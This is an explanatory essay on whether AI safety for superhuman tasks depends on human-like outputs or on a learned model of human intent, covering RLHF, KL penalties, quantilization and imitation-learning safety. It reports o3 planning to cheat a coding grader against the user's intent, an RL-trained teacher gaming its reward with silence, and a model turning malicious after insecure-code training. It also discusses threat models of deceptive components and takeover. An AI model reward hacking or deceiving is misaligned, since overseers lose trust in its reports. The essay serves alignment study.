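# Human-like intent versus human-like outputs when AI does tasks beyond human ability

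## Human-like outputs, human-like intent and tasks beyond human ability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from a huge body of human writing and then from human judgments of their answers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about what this training guarantees once a system takes on superhuman tasks, whose good solutions no human could produce unaided and sometimes no human could check. Some think the system stays safe only while its outputs are human-like, meaning that a human could plausibly have produced them in the same situation. Others think this resemblance matters little so long as the system has an accurate model of human intent, meaning what a person wants done or brought about, including what that person would count as success. On this second view, a bridge design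 that no engineer would have drawn is acceptable if it is what the town wanted.

### How human text and human ratings shape a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer shows a neural network the beginnings of documents such as books, code, news articles and forum threads, and adjusts the network until it predicts well what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what good prediction requires with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to track what each of them believes and wants, as well as get the grammar right.

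A pretrained network continues bad text as readily as good, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that it tends to reproduce harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the network on examples of good responses. The network then writes several responses to the same request, people rank them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method famous in 2022, when raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models that had only been pretrained.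 Developers now also use rewards that don't need a rater at each step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on mathematics problems with known answers and on code that automatic tests can check.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats ratings as noisy evidence about a hidden reward function, from people who differ among themselves. Many functions fit such evidence. Beth Barnes illustrates the difficulty with dog photos in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Suppose every husky in the training set stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in the bottom half" then fit the labels equally well. Nothing in particular would lead a network trained from scratch to the first rule, whereas a person would choose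 it immediately because they already know what dogs are.

The hope is that pretraining does the same for ratings. The pretrained prior (the tendencies and concepts a model gets from learning to predict human text) already includes something like the concept of helpfulness, so a few thousand ratings might be enough to pick out that concept rather than "write long, confident paragraphs". Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, contrasts this with natural selection, which could not have pointed human motives directly at genetic fitness because humans had no concept of it until recently.

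There is decent evidence, some of it unsettling, that human concepts shape what models learn from training. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it began to express a wish to harm people. This effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues favour the explanation that training shifts the model's picture of what sort of character would write such a reply. If so, a little training in malice can spread widely through the same mechanism as a little training in helpfulness. The code in these experiments, however, was well within human ability to write and judge.

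### The worry and the reply

Human text contains no superhuman plans. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, grants that a modest number of examples makes today's models reliably helpful, and credits pretraining for this. But Bostock argues that if further training pushes a model far past human ability, it will have no examples of anything that capable behaving well. It will have to extrapolate, and nothing guarantees that it will do so as humans would wish. *Taking the Training Wheels Off* illustrates the point with Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Asking what Finch would do is good guidance for problems of human size, but there is no data on what he would do with superhuman powers, because he never had them.

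A reader objects in the comments on Bostock's post that novels do contain superintelligent characters, some of them kind. Bostock answers that humans wrote those characters' lines, so the text records what a human imagines and contains no output from a real superintelligence. That seems right for plans. A prior over human outputs gives nearly every superhuman plan a probability close to zero and offers little basis for preferring an excellent unfamiliar plan to a disastrous one.

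The reply is that the prior doesn't need to supply the plan. A commenter on *Taking the Training Wheels Off* suggests extrapolating Finch's values and way of reasoning rather than his specific actions. The system then needs only a model of intent from human text, and can find the means through calculation, search and experiment. A person can want a cure for a disease without knowing which molecule would work. Although human writing doesn't contain designs beyond human ability, it is full of wishes, complaints, praise and regrets that show what people want.

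The post's author is not persuaded, because values need extrapolating too. The author compares this to working out how an adult should live from the values of the kindest child in a group of thirty pre-schoolers, as judged by the pre-schoolers. The comparison may be unfair to a corpus that includes most of what adults have written about how to live. Still, it usefully shifts the dispute to how far a model of human wants reaches beyond the cases people have thought about, which the author concedes would be hard to test.

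### The two claims in notation

Let *s* be a situation, including any request a person has made, and let *a* be an action, such as a piece of text, a design or a plan. H(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a human in situation *s* would produce *a*, and M(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the AI system produces it. The claim about outputs is that the system is safe only while it keeps to actions that humans might take, meaning those with H(*a* | *s*) ≥ ε for some small threshold ε. This claim does not depend on how the system arrives at the action. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that a model may compute its answers in a thoroughly inhuman way and still follow the human distribution of outputs.

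Let *x* and *y* be outcomes, and write *x* ≽ *y* when people want *x* at least as much as *y*. The claim about intent is that a system is safe if it represents this ranking accurately and picks actions whose outcomes rank high, however small H(*a* | *s*) is. An outcome must include how it came about, because a person who asks for a profitable business does not normally want one that profits by fraud.

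A system can satisfy either claim without the other. A swindler's letter and a common arithmetic slip both have a high H, but neither is what the person asking wanted. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is an example of the reverse. Byrnes points out that in 72-hour training runs it surpassed ideas that human players had developed over centuries. Its makers wanted it to win, and it won with play that no human had taught it. However, the rules of chess define winning exactly, so nobody had to learn the ranking from messy human evidence.

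Standard RLHF mixes the two ideas in one formula. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward model's score and let R be the reference model, the one that developers penalise the system for leaving. Training then looks for the M that maximises

average of *r*(*s*, *a*) − β · KL(M ‖ R),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another and β sets the weight of the penalty. The score stands in for the ranking ≽. The penalty stands in, roughly, for resemblance to human outputs, since R learned from human text and demonstrations. The best solution makes M(*a* | *s*) proportional to R(*a* | *s*) · exp(*r*(*s*, *a*)/β). An answer that the reference model would give once in a trillion tries therefore has to score about 28β higher than a near-certain answer before the trained system gives the two equally often. With a large β, developers are trusting resemblance. With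 a small one, they are trusting the reward model's judgment of answers unlike any that people have rated.

The notation also shows that "human-like" is ambiguous. Byrnes considers a problem that takes twenty correct steps in a row, where a pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If further training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model solves the problem in more than a third of attempts. The original model might well have written any one of those steps, but not the complete solution. So anyone who wants to keep outputs human-like has to decide whether the threshold applies to each step or to the whole solution, because a superhuman solution could be made up of steps that each pass as human-like.

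### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Neither claim settles whether a system that has an accurate model of intent will act on it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 planned to cheat the scoring program on a coding task. When researchers then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Ignorance could explain older cases of such cheating, since a program that learned a boat-racing game had no concept of what its designers meant by a race. That explanation does not work for o3 here, although on some other tasks the model did reliably judge its cheating to be acceptable. An answer given afterwards is also weaker evidence about what guided the plan. Carlsmith accepts that a system may understand honesty without being moved by it, but thinks that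 having the concept early in training makes the concept more likely to shape the system's motives. Because his claim is only about likelihood, o3's behaviour is compatible with it. Evidence that a model understands people therefore cannot by itself show that the model is safe.

### Four grades of superhuman task

How much a task relies on the model of intent depends on what people can check. Barnes observes that developers can train an AI model on questions where people can recognise a good answer and on questions that an experiment can settle, but that together these probably do not cover everything the model has learned. Extending this observation slightly gives four grades of task.

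At the easiest grade, humans can check the output itself. An example is a machine-checked proof too long for anyone to read. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People have to trust the checker and read the theorem's statement to see that it says what they meant, but they don't have to read the million lines of proof. H is practically zero for such a proof, but the mathematician who wanted the theorem can still confirm that the proof is sound before relying on it.

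At the next grade, humans can check only the later results. For example, if nobody understands a drug, a chemist can't tell whether it works by examining the molecule, but a trial in patients can test it. Yang and colleagues include observed consequences of this general kind among the sources of reward that don't require a human to judge each new attempt. However, the evidence comes only after somebody has acted, which in this case means after patients have taken the drug. A trial also measures only what its designers thought to measure, for as long as they chose to watch, so it may miss harm that appears after thirty years.

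Some tasks allow neither check, even though everyone agrees on what success would be. One example is a store for nuclear waste that must stay sealed for 100,000 years, if its design rests on geology that no human can follow. The people who approve the design cannot tell whether it will work and will not live to find out, so they depend on what the system reports. Barnes describes how a model trained on questions that people can answer may keep giving the answer a human would give, even where it has worked out a better one. Alignment researchers call such a learned rule a human simulator, and contrast it with a direct translator, which reports what the model has worked out. A human simulator's answer could be entirely human-like and still be useless for judging whether the store will stay sealed.

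Tasks of the hardest grade have no settled standard of success. The example is a plan for a kind of society that has never existed. Its citizens could live under the plan for a century, with every statistic on record, and still disagree about whether it had gone well, and growing up in it might change what they wanted. There may be outcomes *x* and *y* for which neither *x* ≽ *y* nor *y* ≽ *x* holds, and then the model of intent has no definite ranking to match. Some people hope that goodness is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because it summarises what matters for predicting distant parts of the world. The ranking would then extend beyond anyone's present opinions. The philosopher Will MacAskill argued for more caution in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026. In MacAskill's view, people do not know enough about the best possible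 future to aim straight at it, and locking in today's best guesses would risk locking in errors that nobody can yet see.

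## The case for keeping outputs close to what humans produce

People have a fairly good idea of how humans behave. Humans lie, make mistakes and start wars, but none of them has ever wiped out humanity. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that imitation learners, systems trained only to act as a human would in the same situation, probably wouldn't do so either. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans badly in both respects. Because training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from humans, Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts such an outcome should explain carefully how training would fail.

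Keeping outputs close to what humans produce is appealing partly because nobody has to work out what people want. A system could represent human values inaccurately and still be about as safe as a person, as long as it kept doing what people do.

### Planners inside imitators

Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve a component inside a good imitator taking over its behaviour. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The first is that good prediction requires choosing what to attend to, and a component that makes those choices might work out that controlling the world would improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a component has only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest account of its own effects is limited to that computation. The second is that a system able to simulate a person planning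 must itself be able to plan. They accept this but see no danger in it, because a plan computed to predict someone's next word is just data that nothing carries out.

Another objection is that a component with its own aims might imitate faithfully throughout training to survive until it can act freely. Cohen and Hutter reply that its only useful job during training would be to approve human imitation every time. That takes no intelligence, so they expect training to replace the component with something simpler. They rely less on this reply than on the others because it depends on how the network is built. They also consider an idea from the writer Gwern Branwen, that a model continuing a story about a superintelligence might play the part to the end. They answer that a human author can write that the character takes over the world but cannot supply a plan that works.

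Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because human decisions come partly from planning, a flexible model that learns to reproduce them will probably learn a planning process that doesn't exactly match the human one. For example, a person might plan only a limited way ahead, while the model learns the same planning without the limit. The model might then have reasons to gather power even though the person had none. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and says small errors of imitation may be harmless.

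Cohen and Hutter find it odd to suppose that a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to notice that humans don't plan like that. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't try to seize the world's resources to get it right. This seems a good answer where people's behaviour reveals the limit on their planning. It is less reassuring about situations unlike any in the data, because planners with and without that limit might have acted identically until then.

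Matthew Barnett disputed the historical premise in the comments on Vasco Grilo's 2024 forum post of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, so history contains no evidence about what a human would do with that ability. Grilo replied that people care less about extra wealth once they have plenty, and that a good imitator would share their reluctance to take big risks for more. Barnett agreed about the risks but still thought many people would take vast wealth without others' consent if they could. In the same thread, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people actively want human extinction, so it matters whom the system imitates.

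Barnett nevertheless agrees that imitation learning is probably safe, because he doubts that it will produce godlike powers. That seems the sounder reason, but it means that resemblance to humans would protect people largely by limiting the system to roughly human ability.

### Choosing among the best human-like actions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has observed that a perfect imitator can do no more than the humans it copies. Improving on human performance therefore requires some controlled departure from imitation. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one, called quantilization, in 2015, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The system starts from a distribution over actions, such as H, the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by how useful it expects them to be and keeps the top-ranked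 ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the total probability under H. It then picks at random from these, in proportion to H. With *q* = 1/100, the system acts roughly as a human might on the best of a hundred attempts.

The safety guarantee is easy to derive. The kept actions have a total probability of *q* under H. Making their probabilities add up to 1 therefore multiplies each of them by 1/*q*, while every other action drops to zero. So for every action,

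M(*a* | *s*) ≤ H(*a* | *s*) / *q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, with *c* never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

average harm under M ≤ (1/*q*) × average harm under H.

The bound holds even if nobody knows what *c* is, so it covers harms that the designers never thought of. It is also the best available bound of its kind. If a system gave some action more than 1/*q* times its human probability, that action might account for all the harm, and the bound would then fail.

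Suppose that one human-like plan in a million is catastrophic. With *q* = 1/1000, the risk of catastrophe is at most 1000 × 1/1,000,000, or 1/1000. But if a job needs a plan that humans would produce only once in a million attempts, *q* has to be one in a million and the cap becomes 1, which is no protection, because the top millionth might consist entirely of the catastrophic plans. This worst case is quite plausible when the ranking is faulty, because plans that exploit the fault will rank near the top. If the ranking counts only trading profits, for example, a plan that makes a fortune by crashing the market may come first.

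The bound also holds only for a single choice. As MIRI notes, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a system picks from the best half of human actions twenty times in a row, the multiplier on a harm that depends on the whole sequence can reach 2²⁰, about a million. One such harm would be supplying a bomb-maker through a series of ordinary purchases. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but only by assuming that the costs are independent, which they would not be for these purchases.

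*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives three conditions that a real task must meet for the method to help. Doing somewhat better than a human must be enough. People must have put everything important into either the ranking or their own behaviour. And ordinary human actions must not owe much of their value to rare, enormous benefits that the selection might lose. Carey left open whether any important task meets these conditions. The LessWrong forum's entry on *Quantilization* still describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build.

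### The price of an unlikely plan

Developers of language models mostly use a different limit, the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Measured against human behaviour, KL(M ‖ H) is the average of ln(M(*a* | *s*)/H(*a* | *s*)) over the actions the system takes. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural.

Suppose that the plans good enough for some job have a total human probability of *p*, and that the system always chooses one of them. Its KL divergence from the human distribution is smallest when it keeps the human proportions among these plans and multiplies each one's probability by 1/*p*. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1/*p* for every plan, so the divergence is ln(1/*p*), or about 20.7 nats for plans that humans would produce once in a billion attempts. This figure doesn't depend on whether the plans are good. A limit that allows a one-in-a-billion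 cure therefore also allows a one-in-a-billion poison, and only the reward model's score distinguishes them.

A KL budget is also a weaker safeguard than quantilization at the same KL divergence. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/1000 has a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, and in the example above it held the risk of catastrophe to 0.1%. A system required only to stay within 6.9 nats could give the same one-in-a-million catastrophe a probability of about 55%, because KL limits an average of log probability ratios, whereas quantilization limits the ratio for every action. Carey makes a similar objection to combining a score with a penalty for improbable actions, since such a system can still settle on one fixed action whose hidden harm has no limit.

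### When the human is only a learned model

This assumes that H is available, but developers only have a model trained to predict humans. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to such a model may not keep a system close to the humans. Suppose that people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a small probability because it cannot rule it out. A system that takes the action exactly as often as the model predicts has a KL of zero from the model but an infinite KL from the people.

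The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the human and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that fits human behaviour so far has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the twin needs Δ extra bits of code, the imitator gives it at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Evidence from before the event cannot lower that ratio, because both programs make the same predictions until then. After the event, a reward-seeking system can act like the twin for a one-off penalty of about Δ ln 2 nats, however trustworthy the original humans were. More data barely helps, because although the simplest events stop being unprecedented, the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

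Suppose the extra code takes 300 bits. The switch then requires a KL divergence of about 208 nats. A system that departs from its reference model by a tenth of a nat per token (a word or part of one) reaches that total in about 2,100 tokens, or a few pages of text. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL instead of the KL per token.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a system that started from Mixtral learned to write the teacher's side. The teacher earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive, and its total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was limited to 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few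 silences used up much of the limit, but Mixtral itself would then predict more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets a system always do something its reference model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a shy student with silence, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from humans than from the model of humans. The reward was deliberately crude, though, and a condescending silence is far less serious than a catastrophe. The experiment also didn't test the part of the theory that matters most to the danger, which is that the plans earning the most reward are simple.

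The argument for pure imitation still holds. An imitator alone would seldom behave like the twin, because the twin has so little weight. The problem arises when an optimiser searches for behaviour that earns more reward. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation for much the same reason, and they regard long-term planners trained by reinforcement learning as a serious threat. Their conclusion does not cover the common practice of training a language model by reinforcement learning while using the KL penalty to keep it near an imitator.

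Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models differ, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. If the true model of the human is in the set, which is very likely with suitable settings, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would, so staying close to the imitator guarantees staying close to the human. No one yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. On superhuman tasks, the situations will often be so unfamiliar that the plausible models differ, and the people the system asks for help may not know what to do.

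One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The counterargument was that rewards apply more widely, since people can reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it are unfamiliar. Some experimental evidence supports applying caution to the reward score instead of the outputs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training against an ordinary reward model went much better with a KL penalty, whereas training against a deliberately pessimistic one went better without it. It is unclear whether a reward model can be pessimistic in the right places on tasks that nobody can judge.

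### How far imitation can go beyond humans

If imitators could do superhuman work unaided, limiting how far a model departs from imitation would sacrifice little capability. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think they might: predicting people can be harder than being one of them. Someone can easily write down a product followed by its two large prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model given only the product must factor it to predict what comes next, which no human can do for large enough numbers. Scientists writing a paper likewise only have to report their results, while predicting those results requires some understanding of the world. Training a model to predict human text therefore doesn't limit it to human ability. How far a real model will get remains uncertain, since one with limited computing power may gain more from easier predictions.

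The example with primes also complicates the idea of a human-like output, because the factors are what a human document would contain at that point, but no human who had seen only the product could have written them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes a related point about astronomy. A model that has found a pattern unknown to astronomers should still answer a question about where Venus will be on a certain date as an astronomer would, but it should use the pattern to complete a record of where observers saw Venus on that date. A system can therefore give superhuman answers that look ordinary, depending on which human situation the prompt suggests.

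Cunningham lists several ways for an imitator to beat the people it learned from. It can average out their errors, answer each question as the relevant specialist would, and fill in gaps between what different people know. It may also start with better assumptions than people have, or draw on knowledge that they use but can't state. Beating the average person, or even the best single person, is much easier than beating whoever is best on each question. In 2023 Cunningham found little clear evidence of imitators doing the latter.

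In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) isolated the averaging effect in chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. When they made the models nearly always choose their most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best of those players.

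The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a position is often better than the move any one of them would reliably find. The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. Stronger players vary less in their moves, at least in positions common enough to compare, which may be why the third model gained nothing from the vote. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

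Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, went further by simulating experts who each knew only some of the facts about an invented world. When 100 experts each had a random 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing got over 80% right. When the experts wrote mainly about their own specialities and there were enough of them, a model could approach perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The hardest questions required two facts that no single expert knew together. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

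So imitation can produce an answer that no individual had, but in these experiments each part of the answer was already known to someone. Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their framework. Carey expects imitation to produce a system that thinks faster than people but not better. Such a system could still be very useful, because doing years of competent human work in a day would solve many problems that are hard only because they take so much work.

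### Which superhuman tasks are within reach

When people can check the output, human-like attempts are enough as long as some of them succeed. With a proof checker, people can keep sampling until a proof passes, which takes about a thousand attempts if one in a thousand works. A model that has only been pretrained has practically no chance of solving Byrnes's twenty-step problem this way. The further training that makes it solvable moves the model's output away from what humans produce by about 2 nats per step, or 40 nats in all. This is nearly twice the figure for a one-in-a-billion plan, so the whole solution is no longer human-like in any useful sense. This hardly matters for a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

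Quantilization is more useful for drugs and other products that people can judge only by their later results. A chemist could test a compound from the best thousandth of those that colleagues might have proposed. The expected harm during the trial would be at most a thousand times that of an ordinary proposal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how safe ordinary proposals are. This method can't find a cure that no chemist would have proposed.

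A limit on outputs would rule out bizarre designs for the nuclear waste store, but it would give nobody a reason to believe that the store will stay sealed for 100,000 years. Engineers have never observed a store for that long, so the baseline risk that 1/*q* multiplies is unknown. The system would also rank the designs by its own forecast of their success, which people cannot check.

A detailed plan for a kind of society that has never existed has almost no probability under H. A system held close to human behaviour can offer only reforms roughly like those people have tried before. Anyone who shares MacAskill's caution about locking in today's best guesses may prefer such reforms, but offering them amounts to declining the task.

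## The case that a learned model of what people want is enough

A system that stays close to human behaviour has to decline some of the tasks where people most want superhuman help. Researchers who prefer to rely on a model of intent think this gives up too much.

### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. Much writing on AI risk assumes the opposite, that a system that becomes more able will carry its skills into new situations but lose the good behaviour it learned in familiar ones. His argument was prompted by a passing conjecture in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalise better than the models they help to train.

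Reward models are easy to build. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and add a small component, sometimes only a linear layer, that turns the network's internal state into a score. Such a small addition could hardly work unless the network already represented most of what the score depends on. Millidge also thinks that language models are not obviously worse than humans at judging whether conduct is ethical. This is unsurprising, given how much of their training text consists of people judging conduct.

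He also argues that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it, much as checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Most people can tell whether a situation described to them would be good, but few could bring it about. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome would be good can treat it as bad, usually without losing much, whereas a system that is unsure how to do something has to explore to find out.

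All this concerns outcomes, so it is more convincing for some tasks than for others. It is easy to judge that the nuclear waste store should stay sealed, but hard to forecast whether a given design will keep it sealed. Forecasting is a capability, and if Millidge is right, a system good enough to make this forecast will already have learned which result people want. But a reward model in RLHF is given only the design, not what happens over the next 100,000 years. It has to make the forecast itself, so the ease of judging a described outcome doesn't help it much. This also makes proofs an imperfect comparison, because checking a proof, unlike checking a design, requires no evidence beyond the proof itself.

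Treating doubtful outcomes as bad also works better when the outcome is familiar, even if the means are new. A cautious judge can approve a cure that relies on an unfamiliar molecule, because a patient's recovery is a familiar outcome. A rule allowing only human-like outputs would forbid that cure. But a cautious judge would reject an entirely new kind of society because the outcome is unfamiliar, much as an imitator would never propose it.

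Millidge adds some large caveats. People still have to decide whose values to give a system, and he does not fully understand how to instil those values in the parts of a system that act without planning. He also warns that a reward model may generalise well and still have flaws, which training would exploit if developers optimised another model directly against it without restraint. The danger is greater when the model being trained is more powerful than the reward model, as it typically is.

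### How feedback might latch onto human values

Millidge assumes that pretraining leaves values in a form that later training can use. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had examined that assumption in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in some people's bodies. It could predict everything they would ever say about their values, but a programmer who wanted to make those values a machine's goal would not know where in the simulation to find them. Wentworth calls this missing information the embedding of values in the model, and even a model that predicts perfectly may not have a simple one.

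A molecular simulation of a forest would also lack a simple embedding of "tree". Yet neural networks of many designs, trained on many kinds of data, do develop one, such as a single neuron that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, and a network too small to track molecules has to use such summaries. He expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, and he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would learn a simple embedding of human values. He later clarified in the comments that he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident about values themselves, which differ more between cultures.

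Feedback training comes next, and any record of what people want is an imperfect proxy for it. The rule that best fits a set of ratings describes how the raters behave, including their mistakes. Wentworth suggests that poor data might help, because the pretrained network already has the concept of human values but would have to build a detailed model of the raters. If the ratings are too noisy to distinguish the two, training may settle for the concept. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post, put the idea in terms of learning theory. If a learner that already predicts the world well needs few extra bits to describe values, it needs few labelled examples, though it always needs some.

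The data must therefore be good enough to show that human values are the thing to use, but too poor to show how the raters depart from them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that training favours whichever rule gives the shortest description of the ratings, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Picking out the concept of human values takes 20 bits, and describing the raters' predictable mistakes takes another 500. The raters make those mistakes on 1% of items, and they also slip at random 3% of the time. A yes-or-no rating then carries about 0.8 bits, so roughly 25 ratings could be enough to find the concept. Each item with a predictable mistake gives about 4.7 bits of evidence for the longer rule that includes those mistakes, so training favours that rule after about 500/(0.01 × 4.7) ratings, or roughly 10,600. If random slips rise to 30%, the two thresholds become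 about 170 and 102,000 ratings.

So noise widens the window, at least in this example, but predictable mistakes narrow it. If raters make them on 10% of items, the upper limit drops tenfold. Superhuman tasks seem likely to cause such mistakes, because people will keep falling for the same kinds of answers that look right but aren't. Collecting more ratings would then make matters worse. Wentworth allows that there may be no window.

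He gave this second step a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. He made these estimates two years before ChatGPT, and the first step now looks more likely to succeed. The lower figure still seems right for the second step, because OpenAI's o3 could recognise that its cheating went against the user's intention but had planned to cheat anyway.

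In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes called 10% much too high, partly because it is unclear which concept the ratings would pick out. If "human values" means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, Byrnes could look at ten examples and still not recognise the concept. If it means whatever people use the phrase for, a language model can learn the concept from text, but the concept is full of contradictions, and an AI that maximised it might produce little except displays of virtue. Byrnes sees more promise in narrower concepts, such as trying to do what the programmer wants. That is also closer to what someone needs from an AI when giving it a particular task.

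Wentworth expected deception to be the main failure. Developers who try many training methods and keep the AIs that seem to behave well are selecting for the appearance of good behaviour, and nothing in this path would reveal whether the behaviour is good. Watching the AI for longer may not reveal it either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that perfectly predicts the effects of two treatments for its usual patients and always picks the one it expects to work better. It then meets patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two causal models fit all the observations. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%; in the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Someone who has only watched the AI cannot tell which model it has learned, so they cannot predict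 which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues also prove when past behaviour does rule out a choice. Roughly, this is more likely when the new condition was already common in the old setting, which is not promising for tasks unlike any before.

### Redirecting a model's search

Developers wouldn't need ratings to pick out the right concept if they could find it inside the network. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He supposes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has developed very good tools. He also assumes that the network has an internal concept for a suitable target, and that it solves problems with a general search process that can work towards different goals. Developers would locate both and connect the search to the concept. An AI like o3 would then look for plans that fit the user's intention.

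Wentworth guesses that developers will find "user intention" easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values". They would probably have to repeat the rewiring throughout training to keep a half-formed search from settling on some other goal. He would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The target might also stop working when the system revised its basic picture of the world. *The pointer resolution problem* adds that a network might have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but only very fuzzy ones.

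It is uncertain whether trained networks contain such a search process. One commenter on the proposal doubted it because search takes a lot of computation. No network can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of its skill must lie in choosing which few to consider, and the shortcuts it learned for making that choice may suit only the goal it was trained on. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as an example. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its rules for judging which moves tend to win would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

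Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination. He added that people switch goals constantly. Within a couple of years, someone he knew had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas.

The commenters' doubts matter most for superhuman work. If a network's best shortcuts are specific to the goal it was originally trained on, redirecting it towards the user's intention would make it less capable, and possibly too weak to do the superhuman task. The first commenter eventually accepted that a network could have the kind of search Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training.

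### Telling wants from mistakes

A concept of what people want has to be more than a good predictor of what they do. Christiano explains why this is hard using the "easy goal inference problem". A researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The problem is "easy" only compared with the real one, where nobody has the table or the computing power, and Christiano considers even the easy version wide open.

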